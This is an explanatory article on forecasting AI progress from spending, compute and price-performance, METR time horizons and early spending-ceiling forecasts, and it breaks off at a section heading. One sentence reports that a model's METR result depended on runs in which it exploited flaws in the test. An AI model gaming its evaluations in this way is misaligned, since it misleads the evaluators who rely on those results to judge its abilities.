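# Forecasting AI progress from investment, and what happens when spending can no longer keep doubling

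## How money turns into computing power, and computing power into progress

Forecasting AI progress from investment means estimating how capable AI systems will become from the money companies spend building them. The method relies on a pattern of the past fifteen years, in which developers have used several times more computing power each year to train their models, and the models have improved. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, attributed about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to increases in scale. Most of the growth in computing power came from higher spending, and a smaller part from better hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Spending can't keep multiplying every year, because it would eventually exceed what investors, and then whole economies, can supply. Forecasters disagree about what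 happens to AI progress when that growth slows.

### Spending times price-performance

"Compute" is the field's word for the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The amount that a company gets depends on its budget and on what a dollar buys:

compute bought = spending × price-performance

Price-performance is the computing power that one dollar of AI chips buys. Total computing power is spending multiplied by price-performance, so their yearly growth factors multiply too. If a company doubles its budget in a year when price-performance rises by a factor of 1.5, it gets three times as much computing power as the year before.

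Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (version of 5 November 2026) reports that training costs for the largest models are rising 3.5x a year and the performance of AI chips per dollar 1.49x a year. Multiplying these implies that training compute, the total FLOP used to train one model, grows 5.2x a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 5x a year for frontier language models (the most compute-intensive of their time).

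Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so we can calculate each part's share of the growth. In powers of ten, spending adds 0.54 a year and price-performance adds 0.17, so spending supplies about three-quarters of the growth. The economist Anton Korinek did a similar calculation, but worked backward from the growth in compute to the growth in spending. His *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) starts from training compute that doubled every six months, or 16x in two years. Moore's Law, the long-standing pattern of chips doubling in efficiency every two years, accounts for 2x of that. Spending must have supplied the other 8x, which is almost a tripling each year.

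Many writers give doubling times instead of yearly growth factors. A quantity that doubles every *d* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year, so a doubling time of 12 months means 2x a year, six months means 4x, and 3.4 months means about 11.5x.

The 5.2 and 5 figures are only loosely comparable. The training-compute rate covers the years since 2020, the price-performance rate covers only those since 2023, and Epoch AI gives no period for the 3.5x. The training-compute estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4x to 6x, and developers of closed models have released little information since early 2025 that could be used to update it.

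Price-performance improves unevenly. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. This measure rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from Nvidia, the largest supplier. A forecast for a single year that assumes the long-run trend of 49% could therefore be badly wrong even if the trend holds. The trend itself is also uncertain, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%.

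The measure also adjusts for numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses to represent each number. Doing twice as many operations at half the precision leaves a chip's score unchanged, although its FLOP count doubles. Since developers have moved to lower precision, 1.49x probably understates the growth in FLOP per dollar.

Growth in training compute equals, by definition, growth in spending multiplied by growth in computing power per dollar, but published growth rates only fit this identity if they cover the same years and count the same things. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that ranked among the ten most compute-intensive at release, and found that the cost of a training run had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0x to 2.9x). It used a hardware improvement rate of about 1.38x a year. Multiplying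 the two gives 3.3x, well short of the 4x to 5x that Epoch AI measured for training compute over a similar period. Part of the gap arises because the hardware rate held precision fixed at 32 bits, which left out the gains from lower precision.

### Four quantities that people call AI spending

People arguing about whether "AI spending" can keep growing often mix up four quantities. The table gives a growth rate for each, taken from *Trends in AI* and from Epoch AI's *AI scaling* and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's yearly spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The hyperscalers are the largest data-centre owners, which are Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and, in most counts, Oracle.

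| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one frontier training run | 3.5x | 6.6 months | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| A frontier lab's yearly compute bill | Anthropic 4x, OpenAI 3x | 6 and 7.6 months | Epoch AI, November 2026 |
| Hyperscaler capex | 1.7x | 16 months | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| Installed stock of AI chips, by computing power | 3x | 7.6 months | Epoch AI, for 2025 |

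The cost of one training run depends heavily on the accounting. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, but that the run itself cost $40 million. The lower figure is an amortised cost. It includes electricity and the value the chips lost during the run, rather than their full price, because the owner can use them again. A company entering the field needs something like the $800 million, while $40 million is closer to what training the model used up.

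Neither figure includes the experiments and failed attempts before the final run. Cottier and colleagues assume that the total compute for developing a model is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. They also found that researchers and engineers accounted for 29% to 49% of the development costs of four models, once equity was included.

A lab's compute bill covers all its experiments and training runs, plus inference, which means running finished models for users. The bill can therefore rise because customers use the product more, even if training runs stay the same size. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Most of this spending is rent, because Anthropic, like OpenAI, mainly uses data centres owned by cloud companies.

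The cloud companies' own purchases appear under capex, which is on course to approach $1 trillion a year across the industry in 2026. Much of this money buys things other than chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, including the building, its power and cooling equipment, and the servers. The frontier labs also don't use everything the money buys. Meta, for example, runs its advertising and content recommendations on the same kinds of chip.

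The identity also works for the industry as a whole. If capex grows 1.7x a year and price-performance 1.49x, new computing power should grow about 2.5x a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. There are recent signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

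The compute in the largest training runs has grown 5x a year, twice as fast as the supply of new chips. This is possible as long as the largest runs start from a small share of the world's compute and take a larger share each year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Suppose they have 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the industry's as a whole. So growth in training compute could slow even if total investment stayed on trend.

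### Why flat spending still adds computing power

Capex is a flow, the amount spent each year, and the chips it buys add to the stock already running. That stock therefore keeps growing even when annual capex stops growing.

Some rough arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip that serves as a unit of computing capacity.) If the stock tripled that year, about 13 million of those were new. Now freeze spending at its 2025 level, let price-performance keep improving at 1.49x a year, and ignore chips that wear out:

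| End of year | Added during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Total stock | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | 3x |
| 2026 | 20 | 40 | 2.0x |
| 2027 | 30 | 69 | 1.7x |
| 2028 | 44 | 114 | 1.6x |

If spending stayed flat for three years, the world would still end up with more than five times as much AI compute. But annual growth would fall immediately from 3x to 2x, then gradually approach 1.49x, the growth from better price-performance alone. If chips also stopped improving, and each was retired after five years, the stock would level off at about 67 million, equal to five years of purchases.

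When annual spending stops growing, a company that buys hardware can still increase its total computing power, because each year's purchases add to what it already owns. A lab that rents computing power and keeps its bill constant gets more only if a dollar rents more, which depends on the rental market as well as on the chips. A forecaster who predicts "flat spending" therefore has to specify whether the spending is by owners or renters.

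### From compute to capability

Models improve partly because they use more compute and partly because of algorithmic progress, which means finding methods that reach the same result with less compute. If last year's best result needed 100 units of compute and this year's methods reach it with 40, one unit now achieves what 2.5 units did last year. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by this gain. Korinek multiplies compute growth of 4x a year by algorithmic progress of 2.5x a year, a rate he takes from Ho and colleagues (2024), and finds that effective compute grows 10x a year.

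If Epoch AI's current rates for spending (3.5x a year) and price-performance (1.49x) replace Korinek's 4x, multiplying them by the 2.5x from better methods gives about 13x a year. Without growth in spending, the total would be 3.7x, or about half the pace on a logarithmic scale. This is only a first approximation because it assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods at the same rate after their budgets for experiments stopped growing. That assumption is one of the main points in dispute.

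The logarithmic scale matters because capability measures tend to rise by steady amounts while inputs multiply. Under scaling laws, which relate a model's accuracy at prediction to its size and the amount of its training data, each further improvement generally takes a multiple of the resources that the last one took. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, shows a similar pattern over time. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, while inputs kept multiplying. If a fixed multiple of effective compute added a fixed number of points, slower growth in inputs would mean fewer points a year.

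The number of points gained from a given amount of training compute probably isn't fixed, though. Epoch AI gives a rate of only 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, appeared in September 2024, but Epoch AI describes training compute as growing at one steady rate from 2020 onwards. So a change in technique seems to have altered how much capability the same compute produces, and that could happen again in either direction.

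### How soon the money runs out

Spending that keeps doubling soon reaches a limit. If a project cost $10 million and its cost doubled every 3.4 months, it would reach $1 trillion, a 100,000-fold increase, after 16.6 doublings, or about 56 months. In less than five years, the cost would grow from a sum that a start-up can raise to almost 1% of the world's yearly economic output. After two more years at that pace, the project would cost more than the world's entire yearly output.

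Actual costs have grown more slowly, and the date they reach the limit depends heavily on the growth rate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost $40 million to train. If costs grew from there at their rate of 2.4x a year, the most expensive training run at the end of 2030 would cost about $37 billion. At Epoch AI's more recent rate of 3.5x, it would cost about $700 billion. Several existing companies could afford the first amount, but the second would take most of the industry's present capex for a single model. Neither rate can continue indefinitely, but they put the limit years apart, so any forecast that depends on when spending reaches the limit is uncertain too.

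### Two methods and four positions

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past values of a capability measure, such as the length of the tasks that models can complete, and extends the curve. It doesn't require a theory of why the measure rose. An input-based forecast projects the causes of progress (money, compute and researchers) and derives capability from them. It can predict a change in the trend before the change appears in the capability data, which extrapolation can't do. However, it depends on getting both the projection of the inputs and the rule that converts them into capability right.

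Even projections of training compute are quite uncertain. Epoch AI checked its trend by projecting forward from GPT-3, released in May 2020, to see how much compute GPT-4 should have used. Growth of 4x a year implied 1×10²⁵ FLOP and growth of 5x implied 3×10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 actually used 2×10²⁵, which is a good fit, but the 4x to 5x range came from data that included the later models. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have used rates between 3x and 7x a year, which produce predictions about ten times apart in less than three years.

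There are four main positions on what the limits to spending imply. The first is that capability trends have been regular enough to extend directly, without forecasting spending separately. The second is that progress will slow roughly in proportion when spending growth slows, because spending has supplied so much of the growth in compute. The third is that revenue from AI products will keep paying for larger investments, although Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest labs now plan infrastructure that costs far more than their current profits. The fourth is that better software can take over from growth in spending. Supporters of this position can cite *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), which found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by roughly 5x to 10x a year.

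## The view that the trend in capabilities can be extrapolated without looking at money

People who forecast AI progress by extending a capability trend accept that money matters. They argue that the past trend already includes its effects, and that forecasting spending separately adds more error than it removes. Most of them rely on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

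### How METR builds a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. The model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

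The version of the task set that METR released in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. All have success criteria that a computer can check. To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

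P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%. The curve averages over a lot of variation among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first version of the task set. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

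METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against release date for models that were the best of their time, and fits a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. METR (2026) published doubling times for three periods:

| Models released | First task set | Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year on the newer set |
|---|---|---|---|
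| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x |

The first row shows the well-known doubling every seven months. The newer set's figure for that row reuses the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. On the newer set, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

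METR's estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, mostly because METR changed its tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans seems to affect the slope less. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included that uncertainty in a reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the spread between people. But an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope, so a forecaster can trust the growth rate more than the horizons themselves.

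Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor may not always mean the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) estimated how a task's difficulty for AI systems rises with the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the flat range between 2023 and early 2025, so part of the rapid growth in those years may come from using human time as the scale. The flat range can't explain the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, because both models were already past 30 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 3.7 months in the nine months between them.

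### When the models outgrew the tasks

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new task set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models failed too few of its tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has warned since May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on these tasks. Cheating also became a difficulty, as METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test.

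*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's next update, came out in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it includes open-ended tasks and tasks that should take humans far longer than those in the original set. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about 10x a year. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, because few people will take a test that lasts a week.

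We can check the two trend lines against that result. Kwa and colleagues gave o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. Doubling every seven months, the long-run trend, gives about 9.5 hours by September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Doubling every four months, roughly the pace since 2024, gives about 33 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the recent trend came close and the long-run trend was too low by a factor of four.

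Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience when she forecast in January 2026 what the best time horizon would be at the end of the year. She mostly extended the long-run trend, then raised the result a little. Her median was 24 hours and her 80th percentile was about 40. In early March she concluded that the forecast was much too conservative. It isn't clear that forecasting investment would have helped, since her main difficulty was deciding whether the faster growth of the previous two years was a new trend or noise.

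### The second line, from many benchmarks

Forecasters can also extend the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The simplest forecast adds 14 points, the recent yearly gain, for each year ahead. Because the index combines many benchmarks, it depends less on any one set of tasks than the time horizon does. But a point has no everyday meaning, so someone who predicts 28 more points in two years still has to say what a model with that score could do.

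OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their own version of the index. OpenAI's has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

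That figure depends on which models are counted, and it includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi grants in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. Outside forecasters can plot only public models, so they could miss a change in the trend for months.

### Why leave money out

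The time horizon grew close to exponentially between 2019 and 2025, even though the inputs to AI progress changed. Chips improved in bursts, companies raised their budgets at different speeds, and developers moved from models that only continued text to models trained to reason. METR compared the exponential with a linear curve and a hyperbolic one (which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date) on models released up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. If past changes in the mix of inputs left the trend roughly exponential, a forecaster has some reason to expect that the next change will too.

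Developers can also switch inputs when one becomes scarce or stops producing gains. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, described such a switch in October 2025. Scores on difficult tests of mathematics and science had climbed steeply that year, largely without larger training runs, because developers had learned to improve reasoning through reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers). A forecaster who watched only the size of training runs would have expected less progress. Similarly, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration at Anthropic, and attributed most of it, as of October 2026, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

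The gain from such a switch can still be temporary. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and developers could increase that compute quickly because they started from a low level. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a forecasting post from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November does not yet show this slowdown.

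The other argument is statistical. Extending a trend line takes two numbers, today's level and the growth rate. An input-based forecast needs a growth rate for spending, a date when it changes, a rate for price-performance, a rate for algorithmic progress, and a rule for turning all of them into capability. An error in any of these affects the forecast. The two growth rates for training costs given above, 2.4x and 3.5x a year, lead to costs that differ by a factor of 6.6 after five years, and the other inputs add further uncertainty. But the growth rate used in direct extrapolation depends on where the line starts. The doubling times of 89 and 196 days come from the same data set, and after two years they imply horizons that differ by a factor of more than 20.

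People who extrapolate the trend tend to limit how far they extend it. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, by a METR researcher, extended both rates and projected that AI systems could do tasks of one work-month (167 hours) by the end of 2027 or the end of 2029, depending on the rate. The post advises against going much further because the inputs to AI progress may change. AI systems may by then be speeding up AI research, and limits on compute may bind around 2030.

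### Whether the line measures useful work

A trend can continue on a test while the ability people care about lags behind. In METR's November update, models had to design evaluations that METR's researchers might use, and the researchers judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, models managed real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. The gap had also widened since June.

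A change in the mix of work could explain some of the widening. OpenAI warns that its employees may have given the models different tasks as the models improved, and if those tasks were harder, the success rate would have risen more slowly. Even so, the models made considerable progress on OpenAI's real tasks. They completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. METR's earlier work found that time horizons in other domains grew exponentially at rates similar to those in software, though the horizons differed greatly in length. The growth rate may therefore apply more widely than the horizon, though Naam's data are evidence against even that for everyday research work.

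### Time and spending fit the past equally well

The main objection is that we can't determine from past data what the trend depends on. If spending has grown exponentially, any measure that follows spending will also seem to follow a steady trend over time. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because several explanations fit the same data and we can't use the data to choose between them.

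Suppose spending on AI and the time horizon both quadruple every year. One forecaster concludes that the horizon quadruples every year regardless of spending. Another concludes that it rises in proportion to spending. A third concludes that the horizon would double each year on a flat budget, and that quadrupling spending doubles it again. Then, after year 3, spending only doubles each year.

| Year | Spending ($ million) | Time only | Half time, half spending | Spending only |
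|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 40 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 2 | 160 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 640 | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 4 | 1,280 | 64 hours | 45 hours | 32 hours |
| 5 | 2,560 | 256 hours | 128 hours | 64 hours |
| 6 | 5,120 | 1,024 hours | 362 hours | 128 hours |

The forecasts are identical up to year 3, so no statistical test on those years could distinguish them. By year 6 they differ by up to a factor of eight.

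Suppose the logarithm of the horizon is *a* + *b·t* + *c*·log *S*, where *t* is time and *S* is spending. If log *S* rises by a steady *g* a year, the logarithm of the horizon rises by *b* + *c·g* a year. The data are enough to estimate that sum, but not to separate *b*, which would remain if spending froze, from *c·g*, which would disappear. More years of the same steady growth would only make the estimate of the sum more precise.

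Spending has never grown perfectly smoothly, so past periods of slower compute growth offer a partial test, though training compute has grown so steadily since 2020 that there is little variation to learn from. One year after the slowdown in the example, the two extreme forecasts differ by a factor of two, and measurement noise means that one model's result could hardly decide between them. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Detecting an effect of spending would probably take two years, or results from several models.

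METR considered a logistic curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no slowing. It also noted that the early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. This sensitivity is a good reason not to publish a ceiling estimated from the curve, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

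### Moore's law and Wright's law

People who study technology had this dispute long before AI. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that this would continue. The only variable in his prediction was time. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with this prediction. Researchers now use "Moore's law" more broadly for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

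Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936. He found that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number built doubled. Cost is proportional to *x*^(−*w*), where *x* is cumulative production and *w* measures how fast experience lowers cost. On this account, production brings the cost down, and the cost stops falling if production stops.

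If cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law and Moore's law give the same cost curve, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in the 1970s. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by 20%, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, and an observer could attribute the fall to either time or production. If cumulative production began to double only every four years, Wright's law would predict a 20% fall every four years, while Moore's law would still predict a 20% fall every two years.

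Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested the laws on cost and production data for 62 technologies. They used hindcasting, which means fitting a formula to the data available at some past date, forecasting the later years, and comparing the forecast with what happened. Of six formulas, Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. They found that the results were close because production in these industries had tended to grow exponentially, which made the two laws' predictions nearly the same.

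Across many industries, forecasts based only on the calendar were nearly as accurate as forecasts that also used production, which gives some support to extrapolating capabilities without looking at money. Forecasting with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, which can itself be wrong. But production in these industries mostly kept growing along its trend, so the result is weak evidence about what happens after a sharp break. Spending on frontier training runs has been growing far too fast to continue for decades, so a break is more certain here than it was for most of the technologies in the study.

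### Why spending-based forecasts have the same weakness

The identification problem also affects forecasts based on spending. Someone who ties the time horizon to compute, and predicts a slowdown when budgets stop multiplying, has to estimate *c* from the same years in which everything rose together. If that forecaster attributes all of the horizon's growth to spending, the predicted slowdown will be too severe. After the slowdown in the example above, the third forecaster's horizon still grows 2.8x a year, compared with 2x if only spending counts.

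Better models also attract investment, so part of the correlation between spending and capability could reflect investors responding to progress. A regression of capability on spending would then overstate what an extra dollar buys. Separating the two effects requires evidence from outside the trend, such as experiments that vary compute while holding methods fixed. If METR is right about its cause, Anthropic's recent acceleration is also such evidence, because progress sped up when growth in training compute did not. It would show that other inputs can change the rate of progress, but not how fast progress would continue if compute stopped growing.

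This uncertainty matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Starting from a work week in September 2026, the horizon needs about two more doublings to reach a work-month, which takes seven months at the recent rate and 14 months at the long-run rate. If training costs keep rising 3.5x a year, they would be about 2 to 4.5 times as high by then, a large increase that companies might well finance. Reaching 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, takes between five and six doublings. That is 20 months at the recent rate, with costs 8 times as high, or more than three years at the long-run rate, with costs about 60 times as high. A forecaster who extends the slower trend that far without looking at money is assuming either that someone will pay 60 times as much for a training run or that progress doesn't require it.

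## Forecasts that set a ceiling on spending, from 2018 to 2023

Forecasters who take money into account have to estimate how much the richest buyer would pay for one training run, and how soon costs would reach that amount. Several researchers made both estimates between 2018 and 2023, and enough time has passed to compare their forecasts with what companies spent.

### A doubling every 3.4 months

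Most of these forecasts responded to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute of 15 well-known systems. The earliest was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the largest was AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that Google's DeepMind released in October 2017. OpenAI found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months and grown more than 300,000-fold in total. If it had doubled every two years, as in Moore's Law, it would have grown only sevenfold.

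Where a paper described its model in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming they ran at a third of their top speed. The results could be off by a factor of two or three, which is small compared with a 300,000-fold increase. The choice of systems may matter more. Hadshar reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that a later analysis with more data gave a doubling time of about six months.

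OpenAI attributed part of the growth to better chips, but most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the growth. But the largest runs used hardware worth less than $10 million, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI thought the absolute limits were far away and the trend could last several more years. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, told a congressional committee that he expected it to last five more years.

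### Carey's end date

Two months later, Ryan Carey, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, expressed the trend in dollars in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). He needed the growth rate of costs, the cost of the largest run so far, and the most anyone would pay for a run.

Carey estimated how fast the cost of the largest run was growing by subtracting the growth in compute per dollar from the growth in compute. He assumed that compute doubled every 3.5 months, which is a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records that 3.5 months was the figure OpenAI first published. Compute per dollar had improved tenfold every four years over the long run, but only every 12 years more recently. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

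His notes contain a small slip here. They treat 0.97 as the number of tenfold increases per year, when it is the number of years per tenfold increase. The correct calculation, in powers of ten per year, is:

1.03 − 0.25 = 0.78 if chips improve quickly, or a tenfold rise in cost every 1.28 years

1.03 − 0.08 = 0.95 if chips improve slowly, or a tenfold rise in cost every 1.05 years

The correction brings his end dates forward by three to six months, so it doesn't affect the argument. The dates below are Carey's own.

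Carey used a starting cost of $10 million, which covered AlphaGo Zero and the experiments leading up to it. The hardware had reportedly cost as much as $35 million, but DeepMind also used it for other projects. Renting the same chips at public prices would also have cost about $35 million, and Carey assumed that Google's internal cost for the final run was a tenth of that.

He set one spending ceiling for the US government and another for a company. The government had spent about 1% of a year's GDP on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% a year on NASA at the height of the Apollo programme, so he supposed that it might spend 1%, or $200 billion, on one AI experiment. He set the company ceiling at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research and development budget of Amazon or Google.

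Going from $10 million to $20 billion is a 2,000-fold increase, or 3.3 powers of ten. At Carey's growth rates, that takes 3.7 to 4.6 years, so a company would reach its ceiling between early 2022 and early 2023. The government would reach its ceiling after a 20,000-fold increase, between mid-2023 and mid-2024. Carey also considered specialised chips that made compute another 1,000 times cheaper. They would extend the trend by three or four years, which gave him an outer limit of about ten years from 2018. He presented all these dates as upper bounds, because the trend could end sooner if AI research proved less profitable than companies hoped.

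The dates depend little on the ceiling. If a company were willing to spend ten times as much, the trend would last only 1.1 to 1.4 years longer. Starting at $35 million instead of $10 million would end the trend less than a year sooner. The growth rate matters much more. If costs had grown from 2018 at 2.4x a year, the long-run rate that Cottier and colleagues later found, they would reach $20 billion in 2027 and $200 billion at the end of 2029.

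Carey calculated that 3.5 more years of the trend would provide enough compute to simulate a human brain for 18 years, using the median of published estimates of what such a simulation requires. An AI system that learned as efficiently as a human brain might then match an 18-year-old, so he didn't take the end of the trend to mean that AI would disappoint. That amount of compute is about 30 times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

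### Why readers drew opposite conclusions

Many readers took OpenAI's data as evidence that very capable systems would arrive sooner than expected. Ben Garfinkel, who worked at the same institute as Carey, replied in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion. *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post, summarises his argument. People had already seen how far AI had advanced in recent years, and OpenAI's data showed them how much compute that progress had taken. If it had taken far more than they thought, they should expect less from each further increase in compute, and expect progress to slow when budgets stopped growing.

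The post expresses the disagreement as a rough equation:

capability = compute × algorithms

If compute turns out to be much higher than people believed, either AI systems are more capable than they seemed or their algorithms are worse than people thought. Garfinkel favored the second explanation, because he thought observers already had a fair idea of what the systems could do.

Someone who assumed that AI's use of compute had grown at the pace of Moore's Law would have credited the progress since 2012 to a sevenfold increase, or less than three doublings. The compute used had actually doubled about 18 times. If compute was responsible for the progress, each doubling had contributed less than a sixth as much as this person thought. With flat budgets, each doubling would also take two years or more instead of 3.4 months.

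The optimistic reading makes sense for people who forecast from a threshold, such as the compute of a human brain. If AI systems already use far more compute than these forecasters thought, the threshold is closer, regardless of how impressive today's systems look. *On AI and Compute* leans toward this reading. But in the discussion below the post, its author conceded that Garfinkel would be right if researchers could measure capability well and had known how fast it was rising. A commenter similarly argued that people who extrapolate from visible progress should push their dates back if they hadn't known how quickly compute was growing.

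Researchers had no such measure in 2019. The time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index now partly provide one, which strengthens Garfinkel's side of the argument, at least for forecasters who extend those trends without considering the spending behind them.

### Lohn and Musser price the trend

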